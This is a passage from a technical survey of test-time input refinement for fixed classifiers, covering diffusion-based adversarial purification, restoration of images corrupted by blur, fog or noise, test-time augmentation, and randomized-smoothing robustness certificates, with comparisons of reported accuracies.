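| 1.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 93.09% | 87.04% | 69.33% | 89.05% |
| 2.0 | 2, −1 | 92.96% | 79.68% | 72.91% | 86.39% |
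| 3.0 | 3, −2 | 91.46% | 55.79% | 66.27% | 74.86% |

As γ increases from 0.5 to 1.5, clean and robust accuracy both rise. Protecting the image's details does not conflict with resisting the attack in this range, because a target with too much of the coarse view loses the class for clean and attacked images alike. Beyond 1.5, the two measures diverge. Clean accuracy is 91.46% at both γ = 1 and γ = 3, but robust accuracy under the 8/255 limit falls from 85.93% to 55.79%, so clean accuracy alone is not enough to choose γ.

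The table also suggests that the coarse view contributes little to resisting 8/255 attacks. At γ = 1 the target contains only the fine view, yet robust accuracy is already 85.93%. Raising γ to 1.5 adds 1.1 points, less than the reported standard deviation of 1.8. Most of TARO's lead over Score-Opt must therefore come from other differences, such as the noise levels or the way it updates the image, or from an attack that works less well against TARO. The last possibility is serious because, under a more thorough attack on 128 images, TARO with two noise levels kept 71.09% robust accuracy and Score-Opt kept 74.22%.

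The results for the length limit also suggest that the 8/255 attack missed many alterations that would have worked. An alteration of length 0.5 averages about 2.3 steps per pixel value, well below 8, although it can exceed 8 in places. As expected, DiffPure and Score-Opt withstand these alterations better than those limited to 8/255, but TARO without the consistency term does much worse on them at most settings. Adding the term raises robust accuracy under the length limit from 69.33% to 89.05% at γ = 1.5. Wesego and Rooshenas explain this only informally, saying that the term stabilises the difference between the views.

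### Testing the manifold argument

All these methods rest on roughly the same argument. The data manifold is the small part of the space of possible images that contains natural ones. The argument runs:

1. Adversarial images lie off the manifold.
2. Denoising returns them to it.
3. The returned image still shows the original class.
4. The classifier is accurate on natural images, so it now gives the right answer.

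Song and colleagues found that PixelCNN assigned systematically lower probabilities to adversarial versions of CIFAR-10 images than to clean images. The difference was clearest for attacks that make larger changes, and smaller for two attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. But images whose pixel values were randomly changed by up to 8 levels also had low probabilities, and the classifier was much more accurate on them, so a low probability isn't enough to make an image adversarial.

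An image can also fool a classifier without being unusual. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes a search for adversarial examples among the images that Defense-GAN's generator can produce. The search always succeeded on handwritten digits, with a classifier that was 99.3% accurate. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would pass these images on unchanged. The real system often resisted them, but only because it does not find the closest generated image exactly. A different attack on the real system succeeded about half the time. More recent attacks on diffusion purifiers also use alterations that resemble natural variation.

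*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looks for a more specific sign of an attack in the relations between parts of an image. It uses a masked autoencoder, a network that hides some patches of an image and reconstructs them from the visible ones. On clean images, the network relies mainly on similar patches. On attacked images, which people can barely tell from clean ones, it gives more weight to distant, dissimilar patches and reconstructs the image much less accurately. The refiner optimises the input to restore the relations between patches. This method could find alterations that leave each patch looking normal, but an attacker who knows about the refiner could try to preserve those relations too.

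Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean images, but not that the remaining gap is small at the noise level used. The calculation for t\* = 0.1 shows that a coordinated alteration can still stand out from the noise at that level.

Experiments support this premise when the attacker ignores the purifier. AutoAttack examples made for a CIFAR-10 classifier without the purifier reduced its accuracy to 0%, but DiffPure restored it to 89.58%, about the same as the 89.02% accuracy on clean images. When the attack took the purifier into account, accuracy fell to 70.64% under the same limit on how much an image could be altered. Some alterations evidently survive denoising or cause the denoiser to produce an image that the classifier gets wrong.

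Part of the remaining protection comes from randomness. Nie and colleagues also tested a version of the denoising process that adds no fresh noise along the way, which in theory produces the same distribution of clean images. Its clean accuracy was slightly higher, at 90.79%, but its robust accuracy was only 39.86%. If returning images to the manifold were all that mattered, the two versions should have been about equally robust. Nie and colleagues suggest that the random version is harder to attack because its path changes on every run.

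*ADBM* (2024) trains a diffusion model to recover the clean original from a noisy attacked image, whereas an ordinary diffusion model learns only to remove noise added to clean images. Like AAOpt, ADBM therefore needs examples of attacks.

Adding too much noise can change the class of the image that the denoiser returns. Suppose an image consisted of a single number, and natural images were all close to +1 for one class or −1 for the other. With α = 0.9, an image at +1 would have a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.32 after noise is added. It would cross zero only if the noise moved it at least three standard deviations down, which happens about once in 740 cases. With α = 0.5, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.71, and the image crosses zero about 16% of the time. When it does, a denoiser that moves each point to the nearer class would return a natural image of the wrong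 class.

Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) call this purification error in *NADD*, and point out that the theorem about converging distributions does not rule it out. The effect also depends on the task. In face photographs, raising DiffPure's noise level from 0.4 to 0.5 lowered clean accuracy at recognising smiles from 89.78% to 87.62%, but at recognising glasses only from 93.87% to 93.77%. Recognising a smile may depend on finer details that are easier to lose.

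Researchers have tried several ways to preserve the image's class. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) steers the denoising process to limit its randomness. In *Divide and Conquer*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025) argue that adding the same amount of noise everywhere damages normal pixels, so they vary the amount across the image. A classifier's prediction can also be used to steer the result, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that an attack may already have misled the classifier, which would then push the image further into the wrong class.

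Their own method, NADD, uses more noise than earlier purifiers and corrects the image during denoising. The correction aims to keep the result within a ring around the input, neither too far from it nor too close. The outer limit protects the image's content. The inner limit is new, and it is useful because an attacked image usually lies just across the boundary between two classes, so the classifier puts many of the images closest to it in the wrong class. On ImageNet, with alterations of up to 4/255, NADD reached a robust accuracy of 44.23% under AutoAttack, 2.07 points above the previous best. The ring still includes images of the wrong class, so purification error is less likely but still possible.

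Even a perfect purifier would not correct the classifier's ordinary mistakes. Without purification, the classifiers in these CIFAR-10 experiments get about 5% of unaltered test images wrong, even though those images are already on the manifold. Purification may also leave artifacts that the classifier did not see in training. *Defense-GAN* includes the option of training the classifier on reconstructed images to address this, but that would no longer be refinement of a fixed base model.

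An experiment by Zhang and colleagues indirectly tests the whole argument by putting Score-Opt in front of an adversarially trained classifier instead of a standard one. The adversarially trained network was less accurate on clean images, at 92.97% compared with 95.31%. If purification had produced natural images of the right class, this network should have done slightly worse on those too. Instead, its robust accuracy under the 8/255 limit was 72.57%, compared with 71.48% for the standard classifier. The difference is small, but it suggests that some purified images still contained enough of the alteration to mislead a standard classifier. The adversarially trained network reached 72.46% without purification, so Score-Opt made almost no difference to its robust accuracy.

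## Correcting images changed by lighting, blur or weather

Natural shift correction refines images changed by ordinary conditions, such as dim light, camera shake or fog, so that the base model can classify them correctly. Nobody chooses these changes to defeat the refiner, so a fixed set of test images is more informative than it would be against an attacker, who could study the refiner and search for new failures. The changes are also much larger than those made in attacks. Fog can shift pixel values by far more than 8/255, so a refiner that removes only small alterations will leave most of the fog in place.

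The usual tests are CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which contain the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather effects and digital changes such as JPEG compression. Accuracy is averaged over these corruptions, and a refiner may do worse on others.

### Replacing an image with a familiar one

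*Repairing Failure-inducing Inputs with Input Reflection*, by Xiao, Lin and colleagues, describes the 2022 version of InputReflector, which adds two networks to the base model. Each network turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar images get nearby lists. One network sorts inputs into familiar, deviating and foreign, and the other finds the training image nearest to a deviating input.

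Both networks learn from variants of the triplet loss. This compares an anchor image a with a positive image p, which has the same label, and a negative image n, which has a different one:

L = max(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + α, 0).

Here d is the distance between embeddings, and α is a margin. Suppose the anchor is a 7, another 7 is 0.4 away and a 1 is 0.6 away. With α = 0.5, the loss is 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.3, because the other 7 is closer than the 1 but not by the full margin. If training moves the 7 to a distance of 0.2 and the 1 to 0.9, the sum is −0.2, so the loss is zero.

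The sorting network compares images by how distorted they are, rather than by their labels. It trains on clean images, blurred copies and copies blurred beyond recognition, with margins of 0.5 and 1.0. If two clean 7s are 0.2 apart, the loss is zero when the blurred 7 is between 0.7 and 1.2 away and the unrecognisable one is at least 1.2 away.

At run time, InputReflector measures the distance from the input to the nearest training image and compares it with two thresholds. If the distance is below the lower threshold, the base model classifies the input as usual. If it is above the upper threshold, the system raises an alarm. If it is between the two, the system uses the second network, which was trained to pull images with the same label together and push different classes apart.

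Xiao and colleagues tested three classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They altered the images' blur, brightness, contrast, zoom, rotation and shear, but used only blur to train the added networks. InputReflector recognised 75.53% of the deviating images. On ordinary and deviating images together, it raised average accuracy from 49.31% to 80.09%. The table shows averages over the classifiers and alterations.

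| Data set | Base model | Base model retrained with blurred images | InputReflector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 53.9% | 89.1% | 89.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 49.5% | 78.2% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 44.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

The starting accuracy is low by design, because Xiao and colleagues increased the alteration to each image until the classifier first made a mistake, and used that version as the deviating image. Since the base model already got nearly all the deviating images wrong, InputReflector had few right answers to change into wrong ones. A real camera would also produce many altered images that the model still gets right, so the gain would probably be smaller.

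Retraining on blurred images worked about as well, with an average accuracy of 79.71%, and the difference was not statistically significant. InputReflector's average accuracy on unfamiliar alterations was about 91% in the tests with blur, 81 to 84% with brightness, contrast or zoom, and 71% with rotation or shear.

### Refinement or a second classifier

InputReflector returns a stored label, so it is closer to a nearest-neighbour classifier than to a refiner, although it uses the base model's feature layers. Passing the matching training image through the base model would turn it into a refiner, with output f(r(x)). The output would rarely change, because a well-trained model classifies nearly all its training images correctly.

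More importantly, someone can sharpen a blurred photograph without knowing what is in it, but to replace a blurred 7 with a clean 7, InputReflector has to find an image of the right class, which means solving the whole classification problem. The 30.78 points therefore measure how well the second network classifies altered images, not whether the base model benefits from a changed input.

Finding a match of the right class can be harder with other data, such as code. A blurred 7 has thousands of clean 7s to match, but the program most similar to a faulty one may be a version without the fault. Rathnasuriya and colleagues adapted InputReflector to code by training its networks on original and rewritten programs, with the base model's hidden states as input.

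| Task | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy with InputReflector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 62.74% | 62.48% |
| | RoBERTa | 61.56% | 62.48% |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 62.40% | 62.81% |
| Defect prediction | CodeBERT | 81.98% | 80.85% |
| | RoBERTa | 80.02% | 79.73% |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 81.91% | 80.32% |

InputReflector led to losses on defect prediction and small gains for two of the three models on vulnerability detection. The largest gain was 0.92 points, for RoBERTa. InputReflector's corrections added about 5.0 points, but it also made 6.59% of RoBERTa's right answers wrong, which subtracted about 4.1. Rathnasuriya and colleagues attribute the weak results partly to its difficulty in handling the similarities between original and rewritten code.

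### Restoring the image with a diffusion model

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Source*, change the image itself. Their method, diffusion-driven adaptation (DDA), adds noise to a corrupted image and removes it with a diffusion model trained on ordinary images, as DiffPure does for adversarial images. It also guides the denoising so that the result keeps the main shapes of the input:

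1. Add noise to the input x₀.
2. Take one denoising step and estimate the final clean image x̂₀.
3. Shrink and re-enlarge both x₀ and x̂₀, which removes fine detail, and measure the difference.
4. Adjust the partly denoised image to reduce that difference, then return to step 2 until no noise is left.
5. Run the base model on the original and the restored image, and average the two sets of class probabilities.

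The adjustment in step 4 is

xₜ₋₁ ← x̃ₜ₋₁ − w ∇‖φ(x₀) − φ(x̂₀)‖,

where x̃ₜ₋₁ is the result of the ordinary denoising step, φ is the operation that removes fine detail, and w sets the strength of the guidance.

Averaging the model's predictions on the original and restored images limits the damage from a bad restoration. Suppose the model gives "bus" a probability of 0.8 and "airship" 0.1 on the original, but 0.2 and 0.5 on the restored image. The averages are 0.5 for "bus" and 0.3 for "airship", so the answer is still "bus".

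Gao and colleagues measured accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. The table also includes MEMO, which updates the model's weights for one image at a time. ResNet, Swin and ConvNeXt are families of image classifiers.

| Classifier | Corrupted image | Restored image alone | DDA (average of both) | DiffPure | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.7% | 28.4% | 29.7% | 16.8% | 24.7% |
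| Swin-T | 33.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% | 24.8% | 29.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 39.3% | 39.3% | 44.2% | 28.8% | 37.8% |
| Swin-B | 40.5% | 38.6% | 44.5% | 28.9% | 37.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 45.6% | 42.8% | 49.4% | 32.7% | 45.8% |

DiffPure made all five classifiers less accurate, so a good defence against small adversarial alterations can reduce accuracy on natural ones. DDA made all five more accurate, but the two largest improved only because it averaged the predictions for the corrupted and restored images. The restored image evidently contained useful information, but using it alone would have lowered their accuracy by 1.9 and 2.8 points.

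The gains also depended on the kind of corruption. On ten corruptions chosen to differ from those in ImageNet-C, DDA raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 25.8% to 29.4% but lowered Swin-T's from 44.2% to 43.8% and ConvNeXt-T's from 47.2% to 46.3%. On watermarked images, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 47.4% to 58.3%.

No single setting worked best for every corruption, and the refiner has no information at run time about which kind is present. Gao and colleagues' guidance compares shrunken, coarser versions of the images. When they shrank the images by a factor of 8 instead of 2, ResNet-50's accuracy on restored images rose from 9.5% to 19.7% for glass blur but fell from 50.4% to 40.4% for shot noise, a grainy noise typical of dim light. Guidance that keeps more of the input helps with fine-grained corruption but also preserves distorted shapes.

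### Why fog and low contrast get worse

DDA removes fine-grained noise well but often fails on changes that cover the whole image, such as fog, frost and low contrast. This is partly because fog survives when the image is shrunk and re-enlarged, so the guidance in step 4 pulls the result back towards the foggy input. Gao and colleagues also suggest that the diffusion model may treat foggy images as natural, because its training images may include similar ones.

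In *SteeringTTA*, Yu, Oh and colleagues (2025) show a photograph of a fire salamander with artificial frost added to the image. The classifier labelled it a garden spider but had the salamander among its top five guesses. After DDA amplified the frost, the classifier changed its label to "spider web" and the salamander dropped out of its top 25.

Their successor to DDA restores four versions of the image in parallel. At intervals, it scores them with the classifier and replaces low-scoring versions with copies of higher-scoring ones. At first, versions score higher if the classifier's probability stays on the classes that were likely for the corrupted image. Later, they score higher if one of those classes clearly leads. The method corrected the salamander example, but average accuracy rose only from 31.07% with DDA to 31.57%. With 500 images per corruption and a single run, a difference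 this small may be due to chance.

Yu and colleagues also tried scoring the versions with the true label, which no deployed system would have. Average accuracy then reached 33.45%, but accuracy on fog and low contrast was still lower than without restoration. Better selection therefore can't solve the problem if none of the restored versions is good enough.

In *IMSE*, Baek, Yu and colleagues (2026) report much larger losses for DDA on ViT-Base, a more accurate classifier. Their own method, IMSE, updates weights at run time, keeping the directions along which each layer processes its input and changing only how strongly each contributes. The table gives accuracy at the highest severity for some of the 15 corruptions.

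| Corruption | ResNet-50, unadapted | ResNet-50, DDA | ResNet-50, SteeringTTA | ViT-Base, unadapted | ViT-Base, DDA | ViT-Base, IMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 5.2% | 50.4% | 52.6% | 46.9% | 52.5% | 61.9% |
| Elastic distortion | 14.6% | 34.2% | 33.8% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Frost | 20.8% | 27.6% | 29.4% | 52.6% | 35.0% | 70.2% |
| Brightness | 54.8% | 55.0% | 52.8% | 76.1% | 48.6% | 79.8% |
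| Fog | 21.4% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 56.5% | 5.0% | 74.4% |
| Low contrast | 3.0% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 31.8% | 2.7% | 67.6% |
| Average of all 15 | 18.4% | 31.1% | 31.6% | 51.0% | 39.1% | 69.0% |

On ViT-Base, DDA helped with only five corruptions (three kinds of noise, glass blur and elastic distortion) and hurt with the other ten. The drop from 56.5% to 5.0% on fog resembles what Gao and colleagues found when they left out the averaging, so these figures may come from restored images alone. If so, they are a fair test of strict refinement but not of the full method.

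When a classifier already handles corrupted images well, restoring them can spoil more of its correct predictions. ResNet-50 classified only 5.2% of the noisiest images correctly, so almost any noise removal helped. ViT-Base started at 46.9%, and the same approach raised its accuracy by less than six percentage points.

Restoration can also make an image look better but harder to classify. *Restore What Matters* (2026) examines faces blurred by air turbulence. In one case, restoration made the face look clearer but lowered its similarity score in the recognition system. In another, the visual quality stayed the same, but the correct person fell sharply in the ranking. The paper attributes this to training the two networks separately, the restoration network to improve the picture and the recognition network to identify people.

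### Other ways to restore the input

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Everything to the Synthetic*, argue that images produced by diffusion models still differ from the classifier's training data. They therefore also adapt the classifier to synthetic images, which may close the gap but changes the base model instead of only refining its inputs.

Other methods keep the classifier fixed. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes two, OST and TAF-CAL, that split an image into waves of different frequencies. They replace the strength of each wave with values from the training data but keep the waves' positions, which carry much of the information about edges and shapes. This may work better than denoising for changes in overall appearance. The survey also covers Decorruptor-CM, which needs fewer denoising steps, and CloudFixer, which applies diffusion to 3D point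 clouds.

If the corruption is already noise, adding more may be unnecessary. *Test-Time Adaptation in Optical Coherence Tomography Using Trajectory-Aligned Time-Independent Flow* (2026) treats a noisy medical scan as a point partway between pure noise and a clean image. The method matches the scan's distribution of brightness values to that of one step on this path, then runs only the remaining steps. *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (2026) uses a restoration network to clean every camera frame before a robot's control model chooses an action.

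### Updating the weights instead

The main alternative to refining inputs is to adapt the model's weights at test time. Tent, a widely used method, adjusts a small set of weights on each batch of unlabelled images to make the model's predictions more confident, and these updates build up from batch to batch. MEMO makes several altered copies of a single image, adjusts the weights to make the predictions on those copies more confident, and then resets the model.

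DDA treats each image separately, so earlier images do not affect its result, whereas Gao and colleagues found on ImageNet-C that they do affect Tent's. In the table, "mixed" means that different corruptions arrive together.

| Method and stream of images | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.7% | 33.1% | 39.3% |
| DDA, any stream | 29.7% | 40.0% | 44.2% |
| Tent, one corruption, shuffled, batches of 64 | 37.8% | 50.6% | 54.3% |
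| Tent, one corruption, sorted by class, batches of 64 | 10.4% | 7.6% | 30.5% |
| Tent, one corruption, shuffled, single images | 11.4% | 25.6% | 35.6% |
| Tent, mixed, shuffled, batches of 64 | 6.5% | 36.9% | 47.4% |
| Tent, mixed, shuffled, single images | 0.1% | 8.5% | 18.9% |

Tent was clearly better than DDA on large, shuffled batches with a single corruption, but worse on single images and on batches sorted by class. On mixed streams in batches of 64, DDA was better for two classifiers and Tent was better for ConvNeXt-T. For Swin and ConvNeXt, Gao and colleagues let Tent update every layer except the last, which may have made it less stable than the usual version.

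Newer methods have narrowed DDA's advantage on mixed streams. *MoETTA* (2025) describes a weight-updating method designed for such streams, which had the best accuracy in all six mixed settings tested. The method used batches of 64, so these results are not evidence that it works on single images.

Results conflict on whether DDA or MEMO works better for single images. DDA beat MEMO on all five classifiers in tests by Gao and colleagues, but Baek and colleagues report 59.1% for MEMO and 39.1% for DDA on ViT-Base. DDA took 13.5 seconds per image, compared with 0.7 seconds for MEMO on the same graphics card.

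Updating a model's weights can also fail badly. Baek and colleagues found that, on a version of ViT-Base with different pre-training, Tent lowered accuracy on fog from 65.7% to 3.3%, although it raised average accuracy across all corruptions.

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, looked for such losses in each of CIFAR-10-C's 75 combinations of corruption and severity. Tent raised average accuracy from 73.46% to 86.75%. The gain was about 28 points for noise but only 5 for weather effects. Tent and the two other methods they tested each lowered accuracy in six or seven combinations, mostly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus. In those cases, the unadapted model was already at least 90% accurate.

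## Voting over many altered copies of an input

Voting means making several altered copies of an input, running the base model on each, and combining the answers. A refiner such as CodeImprove or TARO looks for one input that the base model handles better, whereas voting can help even if no single copy is better than the original. *Improved Text Classification via Test-Time Augmentation* (2022) reports that using one altered copy of a text made a pre-trained classifier less accurate on average, but that averaging the predictions on four copies made it more accurate.

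Voting helps when the model classifies most copies correctly and its errors on the others are independent. Suppose a task has two classes and the model has a 70% chance of classifying each of five copies correctly, independently of the rest. It then classifies at least three copies correctly about 84% of the time. If the chance for each copy is 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time, so voting makes the result worse. If the model always gives all five copies the same label, voting changes nothing.

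Agreement among the predictions for the copies can also indicate how reliable an answer is, as in CodeDenoise's neighbour check. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) distinguishes this use from averaging the predictions to get a new answer.

### Crops, flips and colour changes

For images, the usual form of voting is test-time augmentation, which makes the copies through simple operations such as cropping, mirroring, zooming and changing the colours. In *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) made 30 copies of each ImageNet photograph by combining two orientations, five crops and three zoom levels. Averaging the class scores over the copies raised the accuracy of the ResNet-18 network from 69.37% to 71.02%, but a little over a third of the predicted labels that changed were wrong afterwards.

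The votes in this table are invented, but the mistaken labels are ones that Shanmugam and colleagues observed.

| Copy | Photograph of a rose | Photograph of a palace |
|---|---|---|
| Original | globe flower | palace |
| Mirrored | rose | palace |
| Cropped to the left corner | rose | dome |
| Cropped to the right corner | globe flower | dome |
| Zoomed in by 10% | rose | dome |
| Majority | rose (corrected) | dome (spoiled) |

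A crop of a rose still shows the petal texture that distinguishes roses from other flowers, but a crop of a palace may show little except its dome. Crops favour small or off-centre objects, so whether they help depends on which object the label refers to. If the correct label for the second photograph had been "dome", the same votes would have corrected the answer. Crops harmed the classification of bougainvilleas most, probably because they often cut out the small white stamen that identifies the flower.

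Shanmugam and colleagues used labelled images to learn how much weight to give each kind of altered copy, without changing the base model. On ImageNet, the learned weights excluded copies zoomed in by 10%. The method raised one network's accuracy on a set of flower photographs from 90.28% to 92.62%, compared with 90.47% for a plain average. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, it was hardly better than a plain average.

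Averaging probabilities uses more information than counting votes. Suppose the correct class in a two-class task gets probabilities of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45 on three copies. It loses the vote two to one, but averaging selects it with a probability of 0.6. Chen, Foit and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?*, found that majority voting lost about 30% of the gain from averaging.

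One study tested 15 networks on four collections of tissue images. Tissue under a microscope has no natural upright position, so the study averaged each network's predictions over the eight versions of each image that quarter turns and reflections produce. Accuracy rose in 50 of the 60 combinations of network and collection, and averaging corrected 1.6 answers for every one it made wrong. The average gain was 1.28 percentage points for general-purpose networks and 0.30 for networks pre-trained on tissue images. Another network, designed to give the same output for all eight versions, gained nothing on average.

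Chen and colleagues also tried averaging only when the prediction on the original image had high entropy. For the tissue networks on the collection with the most classes, this kept about 85% of the gain while making copies of only 21% of the images. Entropy was good at predicting which answers would change, with an average AUC of 0.925. But among the answers that did change, neither entropy nor margin could separate corrections from new errors (the AUC was about 0.56), so a validator of this kind can't be used to decide which changes to reject.

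The same approach works for other outputs and inputs. *FleXray* (2026) describes a system that outlines bones and other structures in X-rays. Averaging one of its networks' predictions over 16 altered copies of each image reduced the number of structure types wrongly marked per image from 3.64 to 2.35. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks, without extra copies, reduced the number more, to 1.43, perhaps because the networks' mistakes had less in common. For source code, *Bridging Pre-trained Models and Downstream Tasks for Source Code Understanding* (2021) averages the predictions on three rewritten copies of a program and adds the result to the prediction on the original.

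### When the copies err together

Making more copies doesn't help if the alteration causes the error. Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, averaged predictions across 50 altered copies of each image in sets of small medical images and found lower accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of model and data set. On images of bowel tissue, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 87.0% to 55.4%. Those images are shrunken versions of a collection on which Chen and colleagues found gains.

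The copies and the training probably explain the difference. Chen and colleagues used exact quarter turns and reflections, while Medeiros combined slight rotations, crops, blur and colour changes on images only 28 pixels wide. Medeiros also trained the networks on unaltered images, so the copies were all unfamiliar to the networks in similar ways. Accuracy fell most with a single altered copy, and adding more copies recovered only part of the loss. The paper's abstract says that more copies reduced accuracy further, which contradicts its description of the accuracy curves. Including the original image in the average helped when there were few copies but made little difference when there were many.

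Mirroring can also change what an image means. A mirrored Devanagari letter, for example, is not a letter in the script. In *Barnamala* (2026), individual networks made between 30 and 43 errors without mirroring. Averaging predictions over the original and mirrored letters raised the error counts of the two worst-affected networks to 88 and 102. For a group of networks combined, errors fell from 30 to 28, with a p-value of 0.029. *Barnamala* rejects this apparent improvement as an accident of the test set because mirroring is not a valid change for this task.

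### Randomized smoothing and its certificate

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to the copies and takes the most common answer. Unlike ordinary test-time augmentation, it can also prove that small alterations won't change the result. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define the smoothed classifier g by

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is highest.

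Here ε is Gaussian noise, drawn independently for each pixel value with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every image closer to x than the certified radius

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

- σ is the noise level, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.
- pA is the probability that f gives the most common class on a noisy copy, or a lower bound on it.
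- pB is the probability of the second most common class, or an upper bound on it.
- Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share p of the distribution below it.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −1.28. The radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof compares the noisy copies of x with the noisy copies of an altered image x + δ. The two sets of copies have the same distribution except for a shift of δ. If δ is short compared with σ, they overlap so much that their votes can't differ greatly. In the worst case with two classes, the boundary between the classes is flat and perpendicular to δ, and the share of the leading class falls from pA to

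Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given point. In the example, an alteration of length 0.3 could lower the share from 90% to about 75%. An alteration of length 0.64 could lower it to 50%, a tie. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius can't be any larger without further information about f.

pA cannot be computed exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it from samples. It uses 100 noisy copies to guess the leading class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on pA, then sets pB to 1 minus that bound. The chance that it returns a radius that is too large is at most 0.1%. The number of copies limits the radius even when all the copies are classified the same way. With σ = 0.5, 100 unanimous copies certify a radius of at most 0.75, and 100,000 certify at most about 1.9.

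Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Predicting its class from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds but gave no certified radius. The system abstains if the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

### What the certificate covers

*RRISE* (2026) notes that the certificate applies to every alteration shorter than R, whatever its source. It holds even if the attacker knows the noise level, the base model and the voting procedure. The alteration doesn't have to resemble the Gaussian noise added to the copies.

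The certificate also remains useful if the image was altered before the system received it. If the original is within R of the received image, g gives both the same answer.

The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so if the base model mistakes a cat for a dog on nearly every noisy copy, the wrong answer gets a large radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a radius of at least r. The guarantee doesn't cover the base model used alone, and an attacker may still be able to make the vote close enough that the system abstains.

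The radius measures Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An alteration of length 0.64 could change one pixel value by 163 of 255 steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 3 steps each. The usual limit of 8/255 per value allows a length of up to 1.74, so the certificate in the example doesn't cover every attack within that limit.

Natural changes can be much longer. Brightening every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 10 steps is a change of length 2.17, although the picture looks almost the same. The smoothed classifier may well classify the brighter image correctly, but the certificate does not guarantee this.

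Other kinds of noise give certificates for other distances. Laplace and uniform noise can give certificates for the sum of the absolute changes to the input, the distance used in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026). That paper reports 86.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, compared with 69.8% for an earlier method. But it approximates the network by a linear function near each input, whereas Cohen's theorem assumes nothing about the network.

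### Putting a denoiser before the classifier

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier in theory, but a network trained on clean photographs usually does badly on very noisy ones. Cohen and colleagues trained their base models on noisy images, but this isn't possible if the deployed model has to stay fixed.

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced a solution, which is to place a specially trained denoiser before the unchanged classifier. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model instead:

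1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Find the point in the diffusion model's noise schedule that matches σ, and scale the image accordingly.
3. Remove the noise in a single step.
4. Classify the result with an ordinary classifier.
5. Repeat with fresh noise and count the votes.

The certificate still holds because the denoiser and classifier together count as f in Cohen's theorem. DiffPure has no such certificate, and it removes the noise in many steps. Carlini and colleagues found that a single step gave better accuracy than many. They suggest that each further step adds noise and can destroy information about the original image. At σ = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 127 on the 0–255 pixel scale, roughly three times that of DiffPure's noise on CIFAR-10.

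The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, using the best noise level tested for each radius.

| Method | Classifier | Images tested | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | trained on noisy images | 500 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues | unchanged | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Same method, smaller classifier | unchanged | 100 | 62% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
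| Hedayatnia and colleagues | fine-tuned | 100 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The last two rows come from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025), which reports the best results in this comparison. The 74% is based on only 100 images, which gives it a margin of error of about 9 points, so it isn't clearly better than Carlini's 71.1%. The rise from 13% to 29% at a radius of 3.0 is more convincing because both figures come from the same test.

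That gain required changing the classifier's weights. The denoiser estimates some of the noise incorrectly, so its output differs from a natural photograph, and Hedayatnia and colleagues trained the classifier on the cases it handled worst. Carlini's figures are the relevant ones for a classifier that must stay fixed.

Purification error, where the denoised image shows the wrong class, can also affect many copies at once. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) call this hallucination in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*. They fine-tuned the classifier mainly on denoised images that it still recognised as the original class. Changing only 1% of the weights this way raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 2.0 from 29.5% to 39.4%.

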